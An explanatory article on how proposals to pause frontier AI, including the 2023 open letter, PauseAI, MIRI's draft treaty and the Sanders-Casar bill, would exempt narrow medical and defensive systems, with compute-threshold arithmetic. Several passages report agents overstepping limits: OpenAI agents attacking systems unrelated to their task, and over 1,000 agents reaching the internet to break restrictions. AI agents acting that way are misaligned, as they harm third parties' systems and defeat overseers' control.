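# Exemptions for narrow and defensive AI in proposals to pause frontier development

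## Why a pause on frontier AI needs exemptions

A pause, or moratorium, on frontier AI is a halt to developing artificial intelligence systems above some threshold, for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. It targets frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. People who propose a pause fear that developers could lose control of such systems, or that someone could use one to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Calls for a pause date back at least to a 2023 open letter, and they usually leave much of AI alone. Hardly anyone wants to stop AI software that looks for tumours in medical images, for example. A pause therefore needs exemptions, or carve-outs, which are rules that let some systems, work or users carry on. An exemption may be an explicit permission, or it may follow from how a proposal defines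 what it stops.

### What a pause would stop

Developers build a frontier model in stages, and a pause can apply to any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes these stages. Developers first gather and clean a very large body of data. They then pre-train a model on it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad base of knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers or training it further on material from one field. Finally, they connect the model to other software, release it and keep updating it.

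Training compute, the standard measure of a training run's size, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion operations) in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

A halt to training prevents new models but leaves existing ones available to everyone, including attackers. The AI company Anthropic imposed a small halt on itself in late 2026, when it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. A halt to release lets a company finish a model but not offer it to anyone outside the company. A pause could also forbid companies to use a model to build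 its successor. This use matters more than it did a few years ago. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes the field's recent acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

The exemptions a pause needs depend on what it stops. If it stops training, a company that makes hospital software needs permission to build its models. If it stops release, a security team at a power utility needs permission to use models that others have already built. If it covers only the use of models in AI research, both may need no exemption.

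A slowdown is milder than a pause and has different supporters. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for a slower pace instead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies on behalf of the forecasting group AI Futures Project that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Either policy needs exemptions, since a rule that restricts only some systems must define which ones.

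### General and narrow systems

A single general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, such as summarising a contract, writing a computer program and explaining a blood test. Narrow AI, as Bengio and colleagues define it, performs one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. Narrow systems can still be complex and dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives self-driving cars as an example of a narrow system, and these are complicated machines that can kill people.

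The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is less clear than the definitions suggest. In ordinary speech, a narrow system is one built for a single task or field, so a model that works only on biological molecules counts as narrow. Debates about a pause generally need this wider sense of the word. Yet Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, and Evo 2, a comparable biological model, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt such models to many tasks within biology. A firm can also train a general model further on X-ray images and sell it as an X-ray reader, which looks narrow to the customer but is still built on a general model.

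Autonomy is separate from breadth, since a general model may only answer questions while a narrow system may act for hours unsupervised. Autonomous AI systems, called agents, plan and take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Some advocates of limits on AI care most about systems that are both general and autonomous. The website Keep the Future Human, which presents an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, opposes building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and recommends "Tool AI" instead.

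### Why protective tools get caught

A pause could unintentionally stop tools that protect people. It may cover a tool directly, because the tool took a great deal of computing power to train or can do more than one thing. It may also affect a tool it doesn't cover, if that tool depends on a model it does cover. Bengio and colleagues note that different developers sometimes carry out different stages of a model's development, so a small company's medical or security product may be a refined version of a frontier model that another company trained. If the frontier model stops improving, the product loses one of its main sources of improvement.

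An exemption for whatever protects people could help attackers, because much of the knowledge used for protection can also be used for attack. Knowledge or tools that serve both purposes are called dual use.

A program that runs a company's website might contain a flaw that lets an outsider take control of the machine. To repair it, an engineer has to find the faulty lines, work out which input triggers the flaw, and check that the flaw is real. An attacker has to do the same. Their work differs only at the end, when the engineer writes a patch (a correction to the program) and the attacker breaks in. An AI system that is good at the shared work helps both of them.

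A software flaw remains dangerous after an engineer writes the patch, because every user still has to install it. Testing by Anthropic suggests that users may have little time to do so. The company's Mythos model wrote a working attack on an already public Windows flaw in well under an hour, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Defenders therefore have a strong interest in AI that finds flaws before anyone publishes them, but attackers could use the same ability to find flaws that nobody has begun to repair.

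Biology offers a similar case. Researchers use software to propose molecules for new medicines, and the software needs to estimate how poisonous a molecule is so that it can avoid harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues describe an early experiment in which researchers took a tool for reducing toxicity and, with only trivial changes, made it increase toxicity instead. Both uses relied on the same knowledge of toxicity, and removing it would have made the tool worse at finding medicines.

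Attack and defence need not gain equally from AI. Bengio and colleagues think the balance depends partly on choices about access, research funding and standards. Restrictions may well hinder defenders more, because attackers can run freely downloadable models on their own machines, outside any company's supervision. Unlike criminals, hospitals and power companies also have to make sure a new security tool is reliable before they depend on it.

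### Too strict and too loose

An exemption can be so strict that it blocks a useful defence, or so loose that it admits offensive capability. Both failures already occur on a small scale in the safeguards that companies put on their own models. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public in June 2026, the safeguards diverted some harmless requests along with the harmful ones, and Anthropic said it was working to reduce these false positives. Biological design tools tend to have safeguards that are too loose. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

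Moving the line usually corrects one kind of error and causes the other. Suppose a regulator scores biological models from 0 to 100 for general ability and exempts every model that scores below some number. A model that designs vaccines scores 60, and a model that is good at designing toxins and not much else scores 50. No line would exempt the vaccine designer and stop the toxin designer. A line at 40 stops both, and a line at 70 exempts both. A line at 55 is worse than either, because it exempts the toxin designer and stops the vaccine designer.

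The score in this example measures the wrong thing. Raising the line lets through more defences but also more weapons, unless no systems score between the old line and the new one. To block fewer defences and also let through fewer weapons, the regulator needs a measure on which the two kinds of model differ. Training data might provide one. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers already leave out information about pathogens, and a regulator could ask whether a developer had done this.

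Even a better measure is limited by dual use. If the same model can design both vaccines and toxins, no fact about the model can separate the two uses. The rule then has to depend on something outside the model, such as who is using it, for what purpose, and under whose supervision.

The two errors also differ in the harm they do and in how easily a government can correct them. An exemption that is too strict causes harm that is hard to see, such as late diagnoses and unrepaired software. A government can widen the exemption when it notices, but that doesn't help the people harmed in the meantime. An exemption that is too loose may do no visible harm for years and then contribute to a disaster. This error can also be impossible to reverse, because once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. People who disagree about how likely such a disaster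 is will therefore disagree about how strict an exemption should be.

### Four test systems

A good way to judge a proposed exemption is to apply it to particular systems. The four systems below range from one that almost everybody would exempt to one that many supporters of a pause would most like to stop.

A cancer-scan reader takes a medical image, such as a breast X-ray, and marks places that may be tumours for a doctor to examine. It defends patients against late diagnosis. Most of the harm it can do comes from errors, such as a missed tumour or a healthy person sent for treatment. Such errors are a real concern, and Bengio and colleagues list medical misdiagnosis among the documented harms of general-purpose AI. But it is hard to see how anyone would turn a scan reader into a weapon, so an exemption that does not cover it is plainly too strict.

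A biological design model learns patterns from biological data, such as genetic sequences, and proposes new molecules or genetic code. It can speed up the search for vaccines and drugs, although many of its designs fail and laboratories have to test them. It could also propose a toxin or a more harmful pathogen. Researchers have already used a model of this type to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though one that infects bacteria and not people. Such a model is narrow because it works in only one field, but it could still be dangerous.

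An autonomous vulnerability finder and patcher is an agent that searches a program for flaws, confirms them, and writes and tests fixes without asking a person at each step. It defends against break-ins and can go through far more code than human engineers have time to read. In a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, one AI system working on its own found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, as well as others nobody had planted. Somebody could point the same agent at other people's software and keep what it found. The agent might also misbehave on its own. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without anyone asking them to.

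The last test system is a general frontier model that its developer offers only to vetted defenders, such as security teams and biomedical laboratories. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a close match on the market. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, but Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields have to apply for Mythos. The test system corresponds to Mythos alone. It could help to defend against almost anything, from software flaws to epidemics, so it could also do the widest harm. A vetted user might misuse it, or a thief might copy it. The model might also act against its developer's wishes, and vetting users does not prevent that.

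### The question in late 2026

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed slower AI development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Eleven days later US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

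## What pause and ban proposals say about narrow AI

Casar said his bill would not pause all AI, and most people who have proposed a pause or ban since 2023 have given a similar assurance, in the proposal itself, in a preface or in an interview. These assurances do not bind courts or regulators, so a developer who wants to know whether a system is exempt has to check the wording of the rule.

Drafters have four techniques for leaving a system alone:

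- **Silence.** The text prohibits one thing and does not mention the rest, so other AI stays lawful because no rule forbids it.
- **Definition.** The text sets a test for the systems that must stop, and any system that does not meet the test may go on.
- **Express clause.** The text names a kind of system and permits it.
- **Licence.** The rule covers the system, but an authority may approve it case by case.

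The technique a proposal uses determines who has to resolve doubtful cases. With a numerical definition, developers can often calculate whether a system is covered before training starts. Under an express clause, the developer must show that the system is of the permitted kind. Under a licence, the developer must wait for an official to decide. If the proposal doesn't address narrow AI, the question stays open until somebody brings a case. Many proposals combine these techniques, and some of the hardest questions arise where two of them overlap.

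### The 2023 letter and the GPT-4 line

In March 2023, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), signed by more than 31,000 people, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter specified that this was not "a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from a race towards ever larger and less predictable models. It also asked researchers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, more secure and easier to interpret.

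The disclaimer does not permit any particular kind of system, although it looks like an express exemption. Narrow systems are exempt because the pause is defined to cover only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Work on a system that reads cancer scans could continue because nobody would have thought it met that threshold.

"More powerful" is harder to apply to a specialised system. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins does something GPT-4 could not, but it can't write a letter or answer a legal question. Which is more powerful depends on whether one compares their best performance or their range. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, said that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold,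 but it gave no number. By this measure, a protein model is exempt if its training used little enough computation, however good it is at its one task. Later drafts, including a model agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a compute cap proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would write a compute limit into international law.

The FAQ also exempted "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market", so both security teams and criminals could have kept using GPT-4. Because the letter covered only training, a company could also have finished a model before the pause and offered it to vetted defenders during it, but could not have trained a stronger successor.

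The exemption covered some narrow biology models that could be misused. To show that AI could already be dangerous, the institute's same FAQ cited the 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to design biochemical weapons. A pause on models larger than GPT-4 would not have covered that model, and the institute did not claim it would. It listed weaponisation among the harms that AI "of any capacity" can cause, and it pointed to other remedies for such harms, including the European Union's AI Act and arms control. The institute therefore intended different rules to cover the narrow systems that the pause exempted.

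The institute compared the pause to the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists combine from different organisms). By the institute's account, scientists and government experts at Asilomar prohibited certain experiments and designed rules under which researchers could safely do others. That approach sorted experiments by what they involved, whereas the letter sorted models by power, and the only measure of power offered was the size of the training run.

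Misjudging which systems to exempt does limited damage if a pause lasts only six months. A hospital that waits that long for better software loses something, but not much. The proposals that followed would last much longer, some indefinitely, so such mistakes would do more harm.

### PauseAI's note on cancer scans

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty, which every member of the United Nations would sign, that would allow developers to train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they can guarantee safety. The group says this "does not target narrow AI systems, like image recognition used for diagnosing cancer". The wording dates from October 2024 and was still on the group's website in May 2026.

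PauseAI defines a model as "more powerful than GPT-4" if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or if its capabilities are likely to exceed those of GPT-4.

The conditions catch different models. Engineers often estimate a language model's training compute as six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text:

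training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 2 × 10^12 parameters and 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so it exceeds the size limit but not the compute limit. A model with 10^11 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds only the compute limit. A developer with a better training method might stay below both limits and still produce something more capable than GPT-4. Only the capability condition would stop that developer. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so applying that condition requires a forecast, and PauseAI does not say who would make it.

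Even with its note on cancer diagnosis, PauseAI's proposal is unclear about whether large narrow systems are exempt. It introduces its limit as one on "general AI systems" but then applies the three conditions to "all AI models". If the limit covers only general systems, a model that works only on biology is exempt at any size. If it covers all models, a biology model is banned once it passes 10^25 FLOP, and the note means only that cancer software is unlikely to get that big. Software that reads cancer scans is safe under either interpretation, so the ambiguity matters mainly for very large narrow models, such as those for biological design.

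PauseAI's licensing rule would cover much smaller models than its general prohibition. The treaty would create an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve new training runs above a certain size. PauseAI suggests 1 billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which the prohibition begins. It doesn't limit the licensing rule to general systems, and the cancer note appears under a different heading. A hospital supplier training an image reader with 2 billion parameters could therefore need the agency's permission, even though the prohibition wasn't aimed at it. PauseAI may not have intended this, since it gives the figure only as an example, but nothing in the text prevents it.

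The same agency would also approve deployments of models of any size. PauseAI would allow a developer to deploy a model only after testers had found no dangerous capabilities in it. A scan reader should pass easily, but the autonomous vulnerability finder probably would not, because testers would flag its ability to find software flaws as dangerous. PauseAI leaves the list of dangerous capabilities to future standards and expects it to change as AI improves. Until somebody writes those standards, the developer of a security tool can't tell whether the tool could pass the tests or would in effect be banned.

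Some of PauseAI's other proposals would slow every kind of AI. The group expects training to become cheap enough that someone could one day build a superintelligent system on consumer hardware, so it suggests limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving computer chips. A company that makes a scan reader uses those methods and chips too, so an exemption from the limit on training would not protect it from slower progress in both. PauseAI includes no note about narrow systems in these proposals.

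### An exception for biology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, thought the 2023 letter asked for too little. In TIME that March, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted a cap on training compute that would fall as training methods improved.

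Yudkowsky said that if he were free to write the law as he liked, he might make one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on text from the internet, and they would have to stop before it began to talk or plan. He said he would drop the exception at once if it complicated matters.

His conditions are more exact than PauseAI's note because they concern the material a model learns from and the abilities it acquires. They also follow closely from his fears, since text from the internet teaches a model about people, computers and the world at large, and planning would allow it to pursue its own aims. A model trained only on genetic sequences is less likely to learn about these things or pursue its own aims.

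The exception would treat the test systems very unevenly. Yudkowsky's conditions guard against a system escaping human control but do little to stop a person from misusing one, so the exception would admit a biological design model trained only on sequences, even though that model might help someone design a pathogen. The exception would not cover the autonomous vulnerability finder, which has to plan and usually runs on a model trained on a great deal of text and code. It would not cover the general frontier model for vetted defenders either. A scan reader wouldn't need the exception if its training run stayed below the ceiling.

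His willingness to give up the exception makes sense for a rule that inspectors have to enforce. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a protein model or a chatbot. If all large runs are illegal, an inspector need only establish that a large run is taking place. An exception for biological runs would also require the inspector to find out what data the developer is using and whether the model has started to plan, and would make it easier for a developer to pass off an illegal run as a biological one.

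Dropping the exception would mean going without any medicines the exempted models might have produced, for as long as the halt lasted. People who agree with Yudkowsky that a single forbidden run could end human life will accept that loss, but those who think the danger is smaller, or that inspectors could reliably check training data, have good reason to keep the exception.

### Silence in the Statement on Superintelligence

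In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a much shorter appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. A draft bill from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes the demand.

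The preamble also states the hope that innovative AI tools will bring unprecedented health and prosperity. It treats such tools as separate from superintelligence, a distinction that Aguirre develops in his proposal for Tool AI. But the demand itself does not mention tools, which stay lawful simply because they are not superintelligence.

By that standard all four test systems are exempt, since even the general frontier model does not outperform every human at nearly everything. But the word "development" is ambiguous. Several companies openly aim to build superintelligence, so each new model they train could count as a step in developing it. The prohibition would then stop frontier training now, including the training of a better model for vetted defenders. Alternatively, the word could cover only a run that is likely to produce a superintelligent system. Frontier training could then continue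 until somebody judged that the next run would do so, which is hard to judge in time.

A short public appeal doesn't have to resolve this, and its brevity lets people sign it even if they would disagree about every exemption. A legislator who turned the same sentence into law would have to choose between the two readings.

The data-centre bill that quotes the Statement would impose a moratorium on building new AI data centres rather than regulate models. An exemption for narrow AI is difficult to fit into a limit on construction, because the same building can train a model that reads scans one month and a frontier model the next. If the moratorium affected developers of narrow tools, it would do so through a shortage of computing power.

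### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Because the penalties are so severe, developers need to know exactly which systems the bill covers.

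The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September, and their description of superintelligence changed in between. The earlier summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to reach that level, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A press release from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, extends the ban to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

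#### Models already on sale

The "match or exceed" test would arguably have banned products already on sale. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI about as capable as a human at most mental work, so a model that qualified would, almost by definition, match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

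The Future of Life Institute had already judged in its 2023 FAQ that AI systems were "human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks". That judgment doesn't depend on what a company's president says about a new product, which readers might discount. If the judgment was right, the sponsors' definition describes some models now more than three years old.

The summary does not specify which humans the model has to match, and this greatly affects how many models qualify. The average adult cannot write a computer program, summarise a contract in a foreign language and explain a blood test, so a general model that is only fairly good at each already outperforms that person across a broad range of tasks. Far fewer models qualify if the comparison is with the best human specialist in each field.

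The phrase about easy modification could also cover a scan reader built on a general model. If the company had only switched off the model's other functions, and an engineer could easily switch them back on, the scan reader would count as superintelligence whenever the underlying model did. A competitor's scan reader that did the same job with a small specialised model would not.

Reports of the text that the sponsors unveiled on 23 September describe a higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), likewise refers to a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Suppose a model were tested on 100 varied kinds of mental work, and it equalled trained people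 at 45 and beat them at 30. The wording of 3 September would ban the model because it matches or exceeds people at 75 kinds of work, which is surely a broad range, but the later wording would not, because it beats them at only 30, well short of most.

The higher bar did not end the complaint that the ban would cover existing products. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had objected on the day of the announcement that a permanent ban went too far, though he thought a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary. In November, Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argued more specifically that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

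The press release of 3 September gives that charge some support. In it, Senator Bernie Sanders's office cites examples of what existing systems have done. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents, it says, found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and AI has been used to create new viruses. The sponsors could fairly reply that a law against dangerous AI ought to cover AI that is already dangerous. But if the law does, the new department's duty to supervise the destruction of superintelligence might extend to models that hospitals and security teams use every day.

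#### The pause on advanced AI

The temporary pause has a clearer boundary. According to Stan, it applies to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Casar's assurance that other AI can continue appears to rest mainly on this threshold, since neither the summary nor the press release of 3 September mentions an exemption for narrow, medical or defensive systems. The definition therefore exempts an ordinary cancer-scan reader, which is far below the threshold, but not the general frontier model for vetted defenders, which is well above it.

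The threshold does not specify whether the pause covers only new training runs or all development of models above it. If it covers all development, a company might have to leave known faults in a medical product unfixed until the pause ended.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", regardless of size, a provision Casar drew attention to, Roll Call reported. These characteristics include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign for officials to watch for, which is much milder than a ban.

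The difference could be decisive for a biological design model. Such a model may need far fewer than 10^25 operations, so the pause would not cover it, but it may still be capable enough with pathogens to help someone design a weapon. If that capacity is grounds for a ban, the bill would permanently prohibit a model too small to fall under the pause, and everyone, including vaccine laboratories, could lose access to it. If the capacity is only a warning sign, a laboratory could keep the model while officials monitored it.

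#### Permission after the pause

Once the pause ended, the bill would require any company that built or sold advanced AI to get a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Stan. Firms would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call. Unlike a compute threshold, this licensing process would let an official examine a defender's particular security system and decide that its benefits justified its risks.

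However, the pause would begin at once and end only when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Until then, the body that issues charters would not be ready to issue any. A company that wanted to train a large model to protect hospital networks could hardly get approval during the pause, when it would need it most. The sponsors could solve this by letting an existing agency approve urgent defensive work in the meantime.

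The department would also oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems. Sanders and Casar give "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" as an example. The word "unauthorized" suggests they want to allow legitimate security testing, in which a company invites someone to attack its systems. But an attack takes the same skill with or without the owner's consent, so engineers cannot remove the skill for one use and keep it for the other. They could only train an agent to refuse when consent is missing, or limit the networks it can reach.

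The sponsors were still promoting the bill on 1 December 2026, while Amodei was calling for a rival law to slow AI development, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### Medicine gets a mention, security does not

The table sorts the five proposals by technique and lists the permitted AI that their supporters mention.

| Proposal | What it stops | Technique of exemption | Permitted AI mentioned |
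|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, Future of Life Institute | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Definition | AI development in general; work on making existing systems safer |
| PauseAI treaty | Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, until developers can guarantee safety | Definition, with a note on narrow AI; licence for smaller models | Image recognition for diagnosing cancer |
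| Yudkowsky's article in TIME | Large training runs, indefinitely | Definition; one express clause, which he would drop if necessary | AI trained solely on biology |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence, until there is scientific consensus and public support | Silence | Tools for health and prosperity, in the preamble |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently; systems at or above 10^25 operations until rules exist | Definition, then licence | Medical breakthroughs, in Casar's remarks |

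Nearly all the examples come from medicine or biology. A cancer-scan reader is defensive in the broad sense, but PauseAI mentions it because it is narrow. The permitted uses in the table do not include repairing software, detecting epidemics or protecting against other AI systems, although the letter's call for work on safer systems comes close to the last.

Supporters of a pause have a reason to talk about cancer, since it helps them answer the charge that they oppose technology. The scan reader is also the easiest of the test systems to exempt. It needs little computing power, does one job and is of no use to an attacker, so any of the four techniques can exempt it.

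Defences against cyberattack seldom have all those features. The best tools for finding flaws tend to rely on general models, and they work faster when they can act on their own. A rule that exempts narrow AI will therefore cover much of the AI used in medicine but little of the AI used in computer security, even if its drafters didn't intend to favour either.

A clause that exempts "defensive AI" by name, though the obvious remedy, would tempt every laboratory to present its next model as a security product. Anthropic could do so plausibly, because it already supplies Mythos to security organisations.

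## Exempting models trained with little compute

A compute threshold exempts any model trained with fewer than a set number of operations, whatever its purpose. Regulators need to know only how many operations a developer used to train a model, so they don't have to decide which products are defensive. A developer gains nothing by calling a model below the threshold a security tool, because it is already exempt.

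### From a count to a legal duty

Developers can estimate the number before they start training. In symbols, the estimate of six operations per parameter per token is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, counting any that the model reads more than once. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each. A model that is only answering questions skips the adjustment, so it needs about two operations per parameter per token.

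The estimate is unreliable for some models. Some use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the result will be much too high unless N counts only that fraction. The result is too low for very long inputs, because many models also compare the tokens with one another, which the formula omits. It is also too low for image networks that apply the same parameters at thousands of positions. Work outside the main training run needs a separate count. *C3P* (2026), a paper on a model of bacterial gene regulation, adds 8.0 × 10^18 FLOP because the developers first ran 26 million proteins through another model.

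A regulator can check the developer's figure against the hardware:

C ≈ chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half speed take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. If a developer declares 10^22 FLOP but has run 1,600 of these chips at that speed for a week, the declared figure is too low by a factor of about 100.

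For a model above the compute threshold, a rule may require the developer to file a report, submit to an audit or wait for permission, or it may prohibit training the model.

### The MIRI draft agreement

At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that relies heavily on such counts. The United States and China would lead it, and it would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. It treats training runs according to their size:

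- **Up to 10^22 FLOP:** developers need no permission and file no report.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** developers report the run in advance, with all their code and data, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** developers may not carry out the run.

For post-training the ban begins at 10^23 FLOP. The draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training.

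Runs that need approval may use only methods on a list kept by the treaty's technical body. The body can ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if it finds worrying abilities. Developers can't lower their operation count by switching to a less precise number format, because each operation in such a format still counts as a whole operation.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore propose limiting training compute. Because algorithms may improve, they set the limit below the level at which they expect danger. The limit is 10^24 FLOP, and they estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025.

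Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This would include a drug company that secretly trained a very large protein model only to find new drugs. Other countries could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military force against the data centre, so such a company would need to be certain that it had an exemption.

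### Permission for narrow applications

Under the MIRI draft, a narrow model above the thresholds isn't automatically exempt. The technical body may authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A carve-out can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for a smaller one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes carve-outs as permissions for specialised training, "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes".

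This could allow a large medical model, but its developer would have no right to a carve-out. Either the United States or China could veto one, perhaps to hold back a rival's drug industry. The list also leaves out computer security. The developer of a large vulnerability finder would have to persuade the director-general that the tool was safe, even though it finds the same flaws that attackers look for.

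Carve-outs would also make inspection harder, as Yudkowsky's exception for biology would, because someone has to check what each large run is for. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is difficult to verify whether an AI project is benign or dangerous. The draft gives inspectors the code and training data, which should help, but a developer could still train a general model on medical text.

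The treaty would also restrict some research, because better methods could produce more capable models without larger training runs. The restrictions would cover research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue as long as it didn't advance general cognitive capabilities.

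Existing models could remain in use. Many are available for anyone to download, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running them. Data centres could also continue to serve existing products under monitoring. The lower limit on post-training is meant to prevent large modifications of these models. Hospitals and security teams, as well as criminals, would therefore keep the AI they had when the treaty began.

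### A stricter cap and a conditional treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an earlier text, also sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP. Its regulation begins at 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. Developers training above 10^21 FLOP must show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.

Miotti's ban covers the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit, with no exception for existing models or for narrow or medical AI. A hospital whose scan reader is a refined version of a large general model could not legally keep using it. Countries may add their own rules, including rules for particular fields, but the treaty does not let them exempt a system from the ban. Its wording is simpler to apply than MIRI's, but it would take powerful models away from law-abiding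 users the day it came into force. Criminals who had already downloaded such models would probably keep them.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty in which the compute threshold triggers an inspection instead of a ban. Developers who exceed it would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues adopt Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's view that compute works as an "initial filter" for models that deserve closer attention.

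An inspection suits large narrow models better, since a developer could exceed the threshold, pass the audit and continue. But the exemption would be only as reliable as the audit. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in how testers phrase a question can greatly alter a model's results, and that the UK's AI safety institute does not think current tests can certify a system as safe. An auditor could probably recognise that a model that reads scans is harmless, but it would be much harder to establish that a model trained on genetic sequences could not help someone make a pathogen.

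### Evo 2 and the 10^24 limit

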